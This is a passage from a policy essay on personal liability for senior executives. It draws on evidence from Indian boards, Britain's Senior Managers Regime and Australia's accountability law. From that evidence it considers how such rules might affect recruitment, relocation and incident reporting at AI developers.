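Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen checked several other board rules that India introduced at around the same time and concluded that they didn't explain the departures. The effect might be smaller at an AI company, because Indian law capped directors' pay and companies had little ability to insure or compensate them. An American study, *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors*, is consistent with the Indian one. After a 1999 court ruling made shareholder lawsuits harder to bring, companies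 recruited better independent directors, though only among some kinds of candidate.

Higher pay for a risky post doesn't have to weaken deterrence, as long as the executive receives it whether or not they are sanctioned. Suppose a bar from office would cost a candidate $10 million. A careful candidate has a 0.5% chance each year of being barred by mistake, and a reckless one has a 5% chance of being barred for good reason. The careful candidate needs an extra $50,000 a year to take the job, and the reckless one needs $500,000. If the company offers an extra $100,000, only the careful candidate accepts.

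If regulators punish executives almost at random, careful candidates face the same risk as careless ones, and the job may go to whoever thinks least about that risk. Punishing only executives who failed to take reasonable steps therefore matters for recruitment as well as fairness.

Banks have had less trouble filling posts than Indian boards. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), most British firms said the rules had not stopped them from hiring people with the skills they needed. Some struggled to recruit from information technology and digital services, partly because those skills were in high demand. This matters for AI developers because most of their senior staff come from technology, where few people have worked under such rules. The PRA had too little data to determine whether the regime had discouraged outside candidates overall.

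Some of the people deterred by personal liability may have been unsuitable for senior posts. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications for such posts, and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected an applicant, so firms presumably withdrew the applications of unsuitable candidates, though they may have withdrawn others for unrelated reasons.

In Australia, banks warned that personal fines would make it harder to recruit executives. Starling Insights reports that the government then dropped fines of up to $1.1 million from its new accountability law, but kept a rule that delays 40% of executives' bonuses for four years. Interviews at Australian banks found few recruitment problems under the earlier version, but the threat was mild. Starling Insights' *Has Australia's FAR Delivered Accountability?* (2025) reports that regulators had not brought any enforcement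 actions under the new law by August 2025.

### Whether the work would move

When HM Treasury asked in 2023 how the Senior Managers Regime affected Britain's competitiveness, over half of the 83 respondents described ways it might do harm. The most common complaint was slow approval of managers, which a third of them mentioned. Some suggested borrowing from Hong Kong, whose Manager-in-Charge system also names responsible executives but involves less paperwork. A few asked for more enforcement against senior managers because they thought the regime was too weak a deterrent. These answers suggest that delay bothers financial firms more than the risk of punishment does.

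No frontier AI developer appears to have moved to another country to protect its executives, but none has faced a serious threat of personal sanctions. Moving would be expensive for a company with data centres, suppliers and thousands of staff in one place. An executive can leave or avoid a country much more easily, as some Volkswagen managers did with the United States. A law can reduce the benefit of moving by applying to every developer that sells models in the country, wherever its managers live.

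This doesn't work for a model the developer never sells. A company could test hacking agents in a country with weak rules, use them only internally, and still damage computers anywhere. Legislators could extend the law to incidents that cause harm within their borders, but they would need the other country's help to question witnesses or arrest anyone.

Risky work could also move to developers too small for the rules to cover. SB 53 requires incident reports only for models above its computing threshold, and LawAI expects smaller models to overtake today's best ones as training becomes more efficient. LawAI recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. That would stop a large developer from avoiding the duty by using a smaller model, but a start-up that had never trained a large model could still avoid reporting.

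### When executives ask for bad news

Personal liability can also improve the flow of information, because an executive who will have to answer for a failure wants to hear about it early. According to Macquarie University, the Australian interviews showed that senior managers consulted risk and compliance staff more, and that committees were less prone to groupthink because members knew that individuals would be accountable. After the chief executive and chairman of the bank Westpac lost their jobs over a money-laundering scandal, other banks spent more on prevention. The researchers thought that some of this spending might not have been approved before the accountability rules.

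In an industry survey cited by the PRA, 58% of British bank employees agreed in 2016 that senior leaders at their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. By 2019, 66% agreed. This evidence is more convincing than executives' praise for their own behaviour, but the survey had no comparison group and the mix of banks in it changed.

Whether liability helps depends on how many problems staff report and how many of those executives fix. Suppose an AI developer has 40 near misses a year. The figures below are invented, except that reports fall by half when staff fear punishment, as they did in the Netherlands and Denmark:

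| Who could be punished | Near misses reported | Share that executives fix | Near misses fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Executives and the staff who report | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Executives only, with protection for honest reports | 20 | 50% | 10 |

In the second row, executives are more attentive but the company fixes fewer problems, because staff hide too many of them. Executives would have to fix more than 60% of the reported problems to make up for the lost reports.

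The third row assumes that executives want to know about problems. If the law punishes only executives who knew about a problem, they may prefer that staff report nothing, and can make this clear without giving an order. A duty to take reasonable steps means that not knowing is no longer an excuse.
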